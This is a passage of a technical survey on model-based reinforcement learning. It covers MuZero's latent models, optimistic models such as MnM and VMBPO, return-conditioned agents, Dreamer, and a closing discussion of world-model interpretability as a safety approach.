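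Guei and colleagues also decoded illegal states that MuZero's search had entered in a Gomoku game. Some followed from placing a stone on an occupied point, and others came after one side had already won. These states decoded into blurry boards. When Black had won and White then also completed five in a row, the model still predicted a win for Black. On average, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. The latent states no longer represented the board accurately, but they still predicted the result, which is all the search uses.

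Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects the model's errors because the search averages many predicted values. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than single predictions did, probably because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the predictions kept missing in the same direction, though only by a limited amount. They also argue theoretically that a search still converges on the best action if the average error shrinks to zero.

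That condition is the weak point of the argument. The researchers measured the averages along games the agents had actually played, where He and colleagues also found the model most accurate. A search also favors actions whose values the model overestimates. When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations, play kept improving in Go and Gomoku and stayed at its peak in Pong, but it got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after several thousand simulations. They suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harmed the search. The policy prior may also protect the search less as simulations increase, because the search eventually tries even actions to which the prior assigns low probability.

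### False beliefs or a richer value function

According to a speculation by He and colleagues, MuZero succeeds because its model provides "a more powerful representation of the values and policies" than a network that estimates values in a single pass. On this reading, the dynamics network is just a set of extra layers in a large value function. He and colleagues lean toward this description over saying that MuZero holds false beliefs about its world. Some model-free agents also have networks built like a planner, and their designers do not claim that these networks contain a model of anything.

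Several facts favour this reading. Nobody assigned a meaning to the latent states, so it makes no sense to ask whether one is wrong about where a ghost is. The Atari agents play well without search. A study by Jessica Hamrick and others, which He and colleagues cite, found that search helped MuZero mostly during learning and, in most domains, improved little on the policy network during play.

The Go results are harder to reconcile with this account. The search kept improving when run for much longer than in training, and it performed about as well as a search that used the true rules. The latent states in MountainCar also preserved the car's position and velocity. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a model-free version of their Ms. Pacman agent with a network of the same size, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But that version lacked both the search and the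 three-part loss, so the comparison does not isolate the model's contribution.

MuZero's model predicts how many points a series of moves will earn, and its search uses these predictions to choose moves. If we count such predictions as beliefs, MuZero has some false ones, mainly about the rewards of moves it does not take. It has no comparable beliefs about the ghosts or bricks in Atari games, because its loss does not specify what a latent state should represent.

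Whether we call the false predictions beliefs or an inaccurate value function matters less than it seems for judging the agent's behaviour. As long as the prior keeps the search on familiar actions, the predictions hardly affect what the agent does. When the search goes beyond those actions, as in the free search on Lunar Lander, the predictions determine which action the agent chooses, and it fails.

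### Successors that predict the next latent state

The accuracy terms in many of MuZero's successors give the latent state a standard to meet. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *UniZero*, trace two weaknesses of MuZero to its design. Training uses only the first observation of each recorded stretch, and one latent state has to represent both the present situation and everything relevant in the past. UniZero encodes every observation separately and leaves the history to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. To the losses for reward, value and policy it adds

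‖ẑₜ₊₁ − z̄ₜ₊₁‖²

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted next latent state and z̄ₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the real next observation. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes this target, and the loss cannot adjust it directly. Otherwise the encoder could satisfy the loss by giving every observation the same encoding.

On Pong, MuZero with a similar loss learned quickly when its input contained four consecutive frames. With only one frame, which doesn't show which way the ball is moving, it did not learn the game within 500,000 steps. Pu and colleagues argue that the loss ties the latent state too closely to a single observation, so the state loses information about earlier ones. UniZero learned in both settings because its transformer stores the history separately.

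A single UniZero model trained on eight Atari games at once averaged a normalized score of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for MuZero. This MuZero also had the extra loss, so the gain came from the rest of UniZero's design. Adding a decoder that had to reconstruct the observation made a negligible difference on Pong and on a memory task, which Pu and colleagues take as a sign that the latent state needs only the information relevant to decisions.

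*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) applies UniZero's latent tree search to planning across many tasks, and *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand several parts of MuZero's tree in parallel. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) notes that MuZero's complexity has held back formal study, so it analyses the same style of learning in a much simpler setting, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

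*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov et al., 2026) introduces COMET, which moves further from a model shaped by reward. Its encoder divides an image into slots, ideally one for each object and one for the background. The encoder learns from images alone, most of them gathered by acting at random, and is then frozen. The world model has to predict the next slots as well as the reward. The goal enters mainly through the policy and value networks, which learn how much weight to give each slot.

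Averaged over eight tasks, COMET scored higher than its competitors, including UniZero, early in training. It learned fastest and finished best on two tasks in which the agent has to compare objects and ignore distractors, but it did only moderately well at pushing a cube and lifting a block with a robot arm. Vakhitov and colleagues think the frozen encoder is the likely reason for the weaker results, since it sometimes merged the cube with the background into one slot. The encoder was trained without reward, so it had not learned that the cube was the object it needed to keep separate.

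## Mismatched No More: models biased toward good outcomes on purpose

The errors in a value-equivalent model leave the agent's values unchanged, and MuZero's errors lie mostly in moves its search seldom considers. Designers can also deliberately make a model wrong about the outcomes that matter most, by training it to predict good ones too often. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposed an algorithm, MnM, that trains such a model and then removes the effect of the bias from the score the agent uses to choose actions. The aim was to end objective mismatch by training the model and the policy on a single objective.

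For example, an agent might choose once between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble pays 10 euros with probability 0.1 and 1 euro otherwise, so it is worth 1.9 euros on average. The safe action always pays 3 euros, so an agent that wants the highest expected reward should choose it.

### Why the best model is not the true one

Let τ be a trajectory, meaning one whole sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) its return. Let p(τ) be its probability in the real environment and q(τ) its probability in the model, both under the same policy. Maximizing the expected return is the same as maximizing its logarithm, and we can rewrite that logarithm as an average over the model's trajectories:

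log Σ p(τ) R(τ) = log Σ q(τ) · [p(τ) R(τ) / q(τ)] ≥ Σ q(τ) [log R(τ) + log (p(τ) / q(τ))]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the shared objective, which never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. The agent can raise this objective by changing its policy or the model q.

The two sides are equal when p(τ)R(τ)/q(τ) is the same for every trajectory. The best model is therefore

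q*(τ) = p(τ) R(τ) / Σ p(τ′) R(τ′)

It sets each trajectory's probability to the real probability times the return, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the gamble, the model's chance of winning is 0.1 × 10 / 1.9 = 0.53 instead of 0.1. A planner that trusted this model would expect 5.7 euros from the gamble and take it.

### The corrected reward

MnM avoids this mistake by scoring each outcome as the logarithm of its reward plus the logarithm of the ratio of its real probability to its modelled probability. A win scores ln 10 + ln(0.1/0.53) = 2.30 − 1.66 = 0.64. A loss scores ln 1 + ln(0.9/0.47) = 0 + 0.64 = 0.64. The gamble therefore scores 0.64 whether the model produces a win or a loss, which is ln 1.9, the logarithm of its true average reward. The safe action has no randomness to distort, so it scores ln 3 = 1.10, and the agent chooses it.

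Other models of the gamble give lower scores:

| Modelled chance of winning | Average payoff in the model | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true) | 1.9 euros | 0.23 |
| 0.53 | 5.7 euros | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 euros | 0.31 |

The true model does worst of the three. An agent that averages logarithms is risk-averse, since a tenfold payoff adds only 2.30 to its score, and the bias toward winning compensates for this exactly. If the safe action paid 1.5 euros, the gamble would be the better choice. The agent would refuse it with the true model, because the gamble's average score of 0.23 is less than ln 1.5 = 0.41, but would correctly accept it with the biased model.

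### A lower bound over many steps

In a task with many steps, the agent collects a reward r at each one, and the model can distort each transition. Eysenbach and colleagues define the corrected reward for a step as

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log (p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The last term is a constant. The reward must be positive for its logarithm to exist. They prove that for any policy and any model, however inaccurate,

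log E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ≥ E_q[ Σₜ γᵗ r̃ₜ ]

where the left-hand average is over the real environment and the right-hand one over the model. A policy that scores well in the model by the corrected reward is therefore certain to do well in reality. The simulation lemma gives a guarantee too, but only in terms of a worst-case model error that an agent in a large environment can't compute.

The proof treats a discounted return as the reward at a random stopping time, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. It then moves the logarithm inside an average twice, once over stopping times and once over trajectories. The step over stopping times loosens the bound in a way that no model can fix. Suppose one policy earns 9 and 1 euros in alternate hours, starting with 9, and another earns a steady 4. With γ = 0.9, their discounted returns are 52.1 and 40 euros. If nothing is random, the best model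 is the true one, and the lower bound is 31.8 euros for the alternating policy and exactly 40 for the steady one. The bound is valid for both policies, but an agent that maximizes it would choose the steady one and earn about 12 euros less.

Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, with a learned discount, that can equal the true value. They prove the return-weighted form of the best model for this version. This model may have to remember the past, because the bias depends on the whole return. If the agent has already earned 100 euros, the possible totals are 110 and 101, so the model's probability of winning would be only 0.11. They had no algorithm for maximizing the tighter bound, so they used the simpler one.

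### Estimating the correction with a classifier

The corrected reward contains the real transition probability, which the agent doesn't know. MnM estimates the ratio p/q with a classifier, a network that learns to tell recorded next states from simulated ones. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives a transition the probability C = p / (p + q) of being real, so C / (1 − C) equals p/q. For a win in the gamble, C is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.53) = 0.16, and ln(0.16/0.84) recovers the correction of −1.66.

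In each training cycle, the agent simulates experience in the model, corrects the rewards with the classifier's output, and improves its policy on the result. Next it updates the classifier and trains the model to produce next states that have a high value and that the classifier labels as real. Occasionally it collects new experience in the real environment. The model and classifier are trained against each other, much as in a generative adversarial network, a method for training image generators, but the value term is new. The lower bound holds only if the classifier is ideal, and Eysenbach and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method.

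### VMBPO and the price of pretending

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, had already trained a model and a policy on one objective. Wei and colleagues credit them with the first such objective that takes decisions into account. Their algorithm, VMBPO, also adds the logarithm of p/q to the reward, but it uses the reward itself instead of its logarithm. The best model then multiplies each real probability by the exponential of the value that follows:

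q(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′))

This puts the gamble's chance of winning at 0.999. The corrected score is 10 + ln(0.1/0.999) = 7.70 for a win and also 7.70 for a loss. The safe action scores 3, so the agent gambles.

MnM and VMBPO both penalize the agent for distorting the probabilities of outcomes. Treating a 10% chance of winning as certain incurs a penalty of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, regardless of the reward. If the reward is 10, MnM counts it as ln 10, which the penalty cancels, while VMBPO counts it as 10, so the agent still gains from the distortion.

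The strength of this effect depends on a temperature η that multiplies the reward. The figures above assume η = 1. Eysenbach and colleagues show that for small η, VMBPO's objective is roughly the expected return plus η/2 times the variance of the return, so it favours policies with uncertain returns. In the example, the agent plays safe if η is below about 0.19, but this threshold would fall to about 0.019 if all the payoffs were ten times larger. MnM needs no such adjustment, because multiplying every payoff by ten adds the same constant to both scores.

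Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the source of the optimism. VMBPO belongs to a family of methods that treat "the agent acted optimally" as an event whose probability rises exponentially with reward, then infer what the agent probably did given that the event occurred. A successful gamble is evidence of good luck as well as good choices, so the inference also changes the probabilities of things the agent does not control. Levine corrects this by holding the transitions at their real probabilities and inferring only the actions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the same correction. The gamble is then worth 1.9 again. The agent still takes it a quarter of the time at η = 1, because the objective also rewards variety in its actions, but larger values of η make this rare.

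Chow and colleagues tested VMBPO on six simulated control tasks, and it had the highest final return on four. On Hopper its return averaged 2,695, compared with 2,203 for MBPO, a widely used algorithm that trains its policy on short simulations from a likelihood-trained model. On two other tasks its lead over MBPO was below 1%, far less than the variation between runs. The simulated robots move almost deterministically, so VMBPO had little opportunity to take bad risks in these tests.

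Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, brings preferences and predictions even closer together. The agent's predictive model includes a prior expectation of the observations it prefers, and the agent acts to bring those observations about. Such a courier would expect to find the battery charged and would recharge it to avoid surprise. The agent need not be optimistic, because the usual formulation keeps the transition probabilities separate from the preferred outcomes. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) compares the theory with Levine's framework and notes that the inferred transitions are biased toward high-value next states unless the inference holds them fixed.

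### What the experiments tested

Eysenbach and colleagues first tried MnM in small grid worlds, where they could compute the right answers. In a 10 × 10 grid, the environment replaced half of the agent's moves with random ones, and the reward was 10 at the goal and 0.001 elsewhere. MnM learned to reach the goal faster than VMBPO and faster than ordinary Q-learning with the true transition probabilities. In MnM's model, the random moves tended to push the agent toward the goal, so simulated agents reached the reward more often, which probably explains the faster learning. For this test, the researchers computed the biased model from the true probabilities and the current value estimate, so the result doesn't show that an agent can learn such a model from data.

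Another test used a coarse model that had to make the same predictions for every cell in a 3 × 3 block, so it wrongly predicted that the agent could sometimes walk through obstacles. The classifier labeled these moves unrealistic, which lowered the corrected reward near the walls, and the agent went around them. Without the classifier term, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

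In a three-state world, the right state gave slightly more reward than the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. MnM chose the left state, which yields more reward overall, and VMBPO chose the right. Eysenbach and colleagues also computed both objectives exactly in a grid world. MnM's objective always stayed below the logarithm of the real return, while VMBPO's objective overestimated it.

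In a tiny test, the biased model also worked for goals other than the one the agent had trained it for. The researchers moved the goal to three other places and ran Q-learning with the old model. On two of the new tasks, Q-learning did about as well with this model as with the true probabilities. On the third, which was the hardest and also required going around the wall, it succeeded only with the biased model. However, the old and new routes overlapped.

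The robot experiments used a different algorithm, MnM-approx. It keeps the new training objective for the model but trains the policy on the ordinary reward, without the logarithm or the classifier correction. Eysenbach and colleagues made this change because the correction penalizes the agent for going where the model is poor, which it needs to do to explore. The correction had clearly hurt performance on a drawer-opening task.

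| Robot tasks | Result for MnM-approx |
|---|---|
| Three locomotion tasks | About equal to MBPO, better than VMBPO (p = 0.04 or less) |
| Four manipulation tasks with a robot claw | Better than MBPO on all four (p ≤ 0.03), better than a model-free agent on two (p ≤ 0.02) |

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the claw results reflect a more accurate model, since contact between fingers and objects is hard to predict. Their own measurements give some reason to doubt this, because on one of the claw tasks the model's squared error stayed slightly above the likelihood-trained model's, even though control was better.

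The drawer task was harder to explore because the researchers had removed the part of the reward that guides the gripper. On this task, MBPO's value estimates rose very high early in training and later came down, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors in its model. MnM-approx had steadier and more accurate estimates. In three of five runs, its model's error fell well below that of likelihood training, but the other two runs seem to have failed to converge. Simulating more than one step at a time made performance worse.

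The models also learned some impossible physics. In a puck-pushing task, the model predicted that the puck would slide toward the robot arm before the arm touched it. In half-cheetah, the model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping than it really was. Both environments are deterministic, so in theory the model should be unbiased, but a limited network leaves some uncertainty in which its predictions can be biased.

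These results give little evidence about whether planning with an optimistic model is safe in a random environment. In the gamble, MnM-approx would count values in raw euros, so its training objective would set the modeled chance of winning at 0.999, as VMBPO does. With nothing to offset this, the agent would expect almost 10 euros and gamble. The lower bound protects only an agent that uses the corrected reward, and the successful robots did not use that reward.

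### Mistaking luck for skill

An agent can acquire the same bias unintentionally. Decision Transformer, a 2021 method for learning from fixed records, trains a network to predict the next action from what has happened so far and the return earned over the rest of the trajectory. When a designer then specifies a high return, the agent takes the actions that preceded such returns in the data.

Suppose the records contain 500 gambles, of which 50 won, and 500 safe choices. If the designer asks for 10 euros, the only matching records are the 50 wins, so the agent always gambles and earns 1.9 on average. Selecting by return raises the gamble's apparent chance of winning from 0.1 to 1, a stronger distortion than MnM's, and nothing corrects for it.

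Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a similar game. A safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When the network has to achieve a reward of 1, it takes the risky action a third of the time, because a third of the successful records contain it. Its average reward is then −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, however much data it has. More data didn't help in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 either. The return-conditioned agent won 57% of its games and did no better with 5 million frames than with 250,000.

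They prove that an agent can reliably achieve a goal by imitating the records that achieved it if and only if the goal carries no information about chance events. Formally, the probability of each next state, given everything before it, must be the same in the selected records as in the full set. Returns usually fail this test in random environments but pass it in deterministic ones, which is why the usual benchmarks of simulated robots and Atari games had hidden the problem.

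Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the trajectories into groups so that knowing the group does not help a second network predict the next state. This prevents a group from consisting only of lucky outcomes. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average and trains the agent on those averages. In the gambling example, one group would contain the gambles, which average 1.9, and the other would contain the safe choices, which are worth 3. No group would average 10, and an agent asked for 3 would play safe.

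ESPER won 81% of its games of 2048 and earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling game, where the return-conditioned agent averaged −0.02. It depends on learning a decent model of the transitions. Paster and colleagues also warn that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings and that the same data can be grouped in many ways.

In driving, the mistake can cause a crash. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car following another that brakes hard at the last moment in half of the trials and speeds away in the others. The car behind can't tell in advance which will happen. When Decision Transformer was given the highest return in the data as its target, it crashed every time the leading car braked. When the target was the average return of the best recorded driver, it never crashed but drove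 too cautiously, and earned 68.9 compared with the driver's 78.6. A target return tuned by hand gave 73.4, but finding it took trial runs, which a designer with only recorded data can't do.

They also found the bias in Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence and searches for the continuation with the highest return. This search treats the next state as a choice, like the next action. If one action returns 10 or −10 with equal probability and another returns 6 or 4 with equal probability, the search picks the first because it can return 10, although its average return is 0 and the other's is 5.

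### Expecting the worst

Villaflor and colleagues corrected the optimism by planning for the worst case. Their method trains one network to model the car's own behaviour and another to model how the traffic responds. Each network has a small set of codes that stand for different intentions, so the planner can simulate every combination, at most 256 of them. It then chooses the behaviour whose worst outcome is best. On the car-following task, this agent never crashed and scored 78.5, almost as much as the best recorded driver.

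The rule compares the gamble's worst case of 1 euro with a certain 3 euros and picks the safe action. It would still do so if the safe action paid 1.5 euros, which is 0.4 euros less than the gamble pays on average. When the odds are known, planning for the worst case ignores them, and this helps only if a bad outcome does more harm than the reward reflects.

Agents that learn from fixed records are often pessimistic for another reason: they don't know the odds. Even a small penalty on unfamiliar actions can help. If the courier's planner had subtracted one euro an hour for delivering on a low battery, which the notebook did not cover, the courier would have kept recharging.

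This caution makes sense because an agent that can't collect new data never finds out that it has overrated an action. If it underrates an action, it loses only the difference between that action and its next best choice.

Earlier work had found penalties for model error critical when learning from fixed data. In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, however, the robots could explore, and the classifier term, which works as such a penalty, held them back. Other methods train the model as an opponent that lowers the policy's return as far as the data allow. If the true environment is among the models the opponent may choose, the policy's return against the opponent is a lower bound on its real return. MnM also gives a lower bound, but it trains the model to help the policy and uses a reward that penalizes the policy for that help.

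### What the correction has to get right

In the gamble, an agent whose model puts the chance of winning at 0.53 makes the same choice as one that knows the true odds, so a false model can lead to the right action if the agent also accounts for the distortion. VMBPO shows that subtracting the distortion isn't enough if the reward is on the wrong scale. The agent also needs a good estimate of the distortion. If the classifier had learned nothing and gave every transition a probability of 0.5 of being real, the correction would be zero. The gamble would then score 0.53 × ln 10 ≈ 1.21, more than the 1.10 of the safe action, and the agent would gamble.

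The classifier has to be more accurate when the choice is closer. With a safe payoff of 3 euros, a classifier that recovered only a quarter of the correction would be good enough. With a safe payoff of 2 euros, barely more than the gamble's 1.9, it would have to recover over 90%. The model gives the same false odds in every one of these cases, although some of the agents choose well and others badly. Inspecting the model alone is therefore not enough to predict what such an agent will do; one also has to know the rule that turns its predictions into choices. Judging the agent by its own beliefs further requires deciding whether the 0.53 or the corrected score counts as what it believes.

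## Dreamer and other agents whose model is trained apart from reward

An agent whose model overestimates its chance of success has to correct for that error to choose well. Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2019, mostly avoids this problem by training the model to predict what the agent will observe, and then training a policy to earn reward inside the model.

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent, which learned to dodge fireballs in a simulated game, already trained its model apart from reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes three networks, each with its own loss. The first learned to compress images so that a decoder could reconstruct them, the second to predict the next compressed image, and the third to choose actions that earned reward in those predictions. Dreamer merges the first two into one model.

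### How Dreamer learns its model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state has two parts. One is a memory h, which a network updates at every step from the previous latent state and action. The other is a block of discrete codes z, which an encoder draws after receiving the current observation x. The model also predicts z from h alone, so it can run forward without any observations. From h and z together it predicts the reward r, a flag c for whether the episode continues, and the observation itself. The loss is

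loss = − ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + D + 0.1 E

D and E both measure the divergence between the encoder's codes and the codes the model predicted. D trains the predictor to match the encoder, while E trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Neither term has any effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. Without this floor, the encoder could make prediction trivial by leaving out most of the information in the image.

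The first term favours latent states from which the whole image can be reconstructed, including details that have no effect on reward. E counteracts this by favouring latent states without unpredictable detail. A large weight on E helps in complex 3D scenes, where much of the detail doesn't matter for control, but games with static backgrounds need a smaller weight because a single pixel can matter. Earlier versions needed a different weight for each kind of environment. With the floor and the small weight of 0.1, Hafner and colleagues could use the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

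The policy learns entirely from latent states. Starting from a recorded situation, the model and the policy generate 16 steps together, and a value network estimates the rewards after that. DreamerV3 doesn't search when it acts in the real environment. It scored higher than MuZero across 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation. In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps without human data. Finding one requires a chain of 12 items and takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

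### Where reward still enters

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls the representation that Dreamer learns task-agnostic. That is only roughly true of DreamerV3, because one term of its loss trains the latent state to predict reward. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues compared runs in which errors in predicted reward and value could not adjust the latent states with runs in which reconstruction errors could not. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Because the comparison measured scores, it doesn't show how much the reward term changed what the latent states contain. MuZero is at the other extreme, since it has no reconstruction loss.

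Dreamer 4 postpones the use of reward. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train it in three phases:

1. A network learns to compress video frames and reconstruct them, and a second network learns to predict the next compressed frames from mouse and keyboard actions. Reward plays no part.
2. The designers add an input that names the current task, and outputs that predict the player's actions and the rewards. The prediction network continues to learn from video while it learns these new outputs, so reward now influences its parameters.
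3. The designers freeze that network and train only the policy and value outputs, on sequences that the model generates.

In the second phase, the parts of the network that predict video cannot read the task input. Hafner and colleagues consider this crucial. Players whose task is to collect wood usually get it, so a model that could read the task might predict that wood will appear whatever the player does.

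They also train the model's video predictions only on random sequences, which make up half of the training data. In the other half, a player accomplished a task. The policy imitates only these successful sequences, which would make the model optimistic if it learned its predictions from them. For example, the gamble from the previous section wins one time in ten. If every sequence were a gamble and the model learned from both halves, it would estimate the chance of winning as 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. MnM's designers aimed for a similar value, 0.53, on purpose, but here nothing would correct for the optimism.

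Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without taking any actions in the game. Over 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the pickaxe 11% of the time. VPT, an earlier agent trained on about a hundred times as much data, rarely got further than making sticks. When Hafner and colleagues trained a policy only to imitate the players, it did better starting from the video model than from Gemma 3, so video prediction had taught the network a lot that was useful for acting.

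### What reconstruction wastes

Reconstructing the whole image can still waste a network's capacity. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels, a ball covers 4 of them, and the ball's brightness differs from the background by 1. A model that leaves out the ball has a squared error of 4 on those pixels. If its error on each of the other 4,092 pixels is 0.1, the background adds 40.9. Reducing that error from 0.1 to 0.09 saves about 7.8, nearly twice as much as drawing the ball. A small network trained on this loss will therefore improve the background before it learns to draw the ball, even if the score depends only on the ball.

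Zenke Lab's announcement *New paper* (2026) makes this complaint too, saying that Dreamer can focus on visually rich but irrelevant details. It also concedes that agents without reconstruction had consistently done worse on challenging benchmarks. The group's own variant, Dreamer-CDP, learns without reconstructing pixels and is meant to close that gap. *R2-Dreamer*, another variant without a decoder, trained faster and was competitive on two standard sets of robot tasks. It beat its rivals on DMC-Subtle, a new benchmark in which the objects that matter are tiny. R2-Dreamer's designers created that benchmark, so the result shows that the weakness exists but gives less evidence of how often it matters.

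Reconstruction seems to do little harm in the ordinary benchmarks. ProcGen, a set of 16 games, deliberately includes visual distractions, and DreamerV3 matched a specialized algorithm on it. That algorithm was model-free, so the comparison doesn't show what a decision-aware model would have gained. VaGraM's tests with distractors on Hopper come closer to showing this, but the robot's observations were short lists of numbers, and a video background is a much larger burden on a model.

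Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, far more than these agents, but the items in the player's inventory still sometimes come out unclear or change over time in the video it generates. An inventory slot takes up a tiny part of the screen, but its contents determine whether the player can make a pickaxe.

### What a faithful model is worth when the task changes

Predicting irrelevant details helps if they later become relevant. A value-aware loss did not penalize the courier's model that swapped the two river banks, because the pay was the same on both. That model gave a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9 for ending an hour of delivering on the north bank. Now suppose the city fines couriers 12 euros for every hour that ends on the north bank, and the charging station is on the south bank. An hour of delivering on a charged battery then earns 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8 euros on average, so the courier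 should stop delivering.

A planner with the accurate model needs only information about the fine to adjust its plan. Given the same correct information, a planner with the other model predicts earnings of 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 8.8 euros an hour and continues as before. It predicts a return of 64.7 euros from a charged battery, but the real return is −5.9 euros.

There are fewer experiments on changed environments than this argument would suggest. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents in small grid worlds and then changed a rule without signaling the change to them. He compared DreamerV2 with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, and with his own WorldCloner, which uses explicit rules as its world model.

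| What changed | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Adapted first | Adapted second | Adapted last |
| Lava becomes harmful | Adapted fully, level with WorldCloner | Adapted fully, level with DreamerV2 | Slower, and never regained full performance |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | Never found the shortcut | Adapted faster than PPO | Adapted more slowly |

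When lava becomes harmful, the agent walks into it, the model's prediction fails, and the new records correct the model. DreamerV2 probably failed the test in the last row because the agent has no reason to step on lava that has become safe, so no record ever contradicts the old prediction. A value-aware model has the same problem when its value estimate is flat, and a loss without reward doesn't prevent it. Balloch's results average only three runs per method, and all three tests changed the rules of the world, so none tested a change in the agent's goal alone.

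Dreamer 4 gives a different kind of evidence for reuse. Hafner and colleagues trained it on video of the whole of Minecraft but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary world, the Overworld. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the game's two other dimensions, which look quite different. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 76% and 80% of the gain from training with all the recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the possible gain on one measure and all of it on the other. Most video has no record of actions or reward, so a model trained only on reward and value could learn nothing from it.

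A model that is trained once and then frozen also goes out of date. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) describes a common practice of adapting a simulator to an agent's behaviour and then freezing it while the agent's policy improves. The simulated experience is reusable, but the simulator can't learn from what the improved policy uncovers. The paper's own agent, DWELL, updates its model with new real experience throughout training, as earlier versions of Dreamer did. An interview on the podcast TalkRL describes those versions as going back to the real environment to fill gaps in the model, which Dreamer 4 cannot do when it learns from a fixed set of recordings.

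### Predicting the next latent state

Some designers drop the decoder and train the model to predict its own next latent state. TD-MPC2, a 2023 agent by Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, combines a latent-prediction loss like UniZero's with losses for reward and value. It falls between Dreamer and MuZero because its model is trained to predict more than value but not to reconstruct images.

In the key-and-door world from Wang and colleagues' experiments, a reconstruction loss requires the latent state to include all the distractors, such as the fixed colour, the flipping bit and the randomly jumping object. A latent prediction loss discourages encoding the jumping object, because its position can't be predicted. That object is also the hardest distractor to model and was never likely to be useful. The loss allows the latent state to include the colour and the bit, which are easy to predict,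 but doesn't require it to. When the colour later starts to mark the hazard, an agent trained this way may or may not have kept it.

UniZero needs a slowly changing copy of its encoder to stop this loss from reducing every observation to the same code. TD-MPC2's reward and value terms also penalize such a collapse, so reward helps determine what the latent state contains. Aligned Latent Models, a 2022 method by Raj Ghugare and colleagues, goes further by training the encoder, the latent model and the policy on one lower bound on the return. It is closely related to MnM, and its policy gives up some reward to stay where the latent predictions agree with the encoder.

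Yu and colleagues treat the resemblance between latent prediction losses and value equivalence as an informal analogy, because value equivalence is defined for a stated set of policies and functions, while a latent prediction loss is defined without one.

### Caring about decisions without bending the model

A designer can make a model serve decisions without making it inaccurate. Wei and colleagues count a method as decision-aware if its model training accounts for the policy or its policy training accounts for the model's errors. One method of the second kind weights each simulated trajectory by the ratio of its probability in the real environment to its probability under the model. This works with a model trained on any objective, including plain likelihood. Each weight is a product of ratios, one per step, so the estimate becomes very noisy over long trajectories.

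Reweighting the training data can also leave the model unbiased, as long as the weights depend only on the state and action. In the courier's notebook, 30 of the 50 hours of delivering on a charged battery left it charged. If the designer triples the weight of all 50 because deliveries matter more than other records, the estimated probability of staying charged is 90/150, still 0.6. If the designer doubles the weight of only the 30 good outcomes, it becomes 60/80, or 0.75. The first kind of weighting affects where a network with limited capacity is most accurate, whereas favoring good outcomes makes its predictions optimistic. Dreamer 4's rule about successful sequences follows the same distinction.

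### The case for a model that people can inspect

Wei and colleagues note that designers can use an explicit model to examine an agent's decisions and find the causes of its failures. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* builds a plan for AI safety on this idea. It argues that being able to read and edit an advanced AI's world model would be enough, even if the AI's plans and values stayed opaque.

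The argument is that it is hard to specify what people want because they value abstract things, such as fairness or someone's wellbeing, while a designer can usually measure only simple signals. If people could find the abstract concepts in the AI's world model, they could use them to define its goal. They could then discard the rest of the AI and train a new policy on the model, so the old policy's goals would not carry over. In the courier's case, the overseer would locate the river banks in the model, attach the fine to one of them and train again.

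The plan requires the banks to be in the model. The essay relies on the Gooder Regulator Theorem to argue that a capable AI will have a world model. According to the theorem, an optimal agent's summary of its training data has to contain everything that affects its best choice. But a minimal summary leaves out the rest. The essay's example is a self-driving car that doesn't need to register planes in the sky. If an overseer later wanted the car to react to a plane making an emergency landing, its model would have no representation of planes to attach the rule to. The theorem therefore also explains why a reward-shaped model may lack what an overseer needs.

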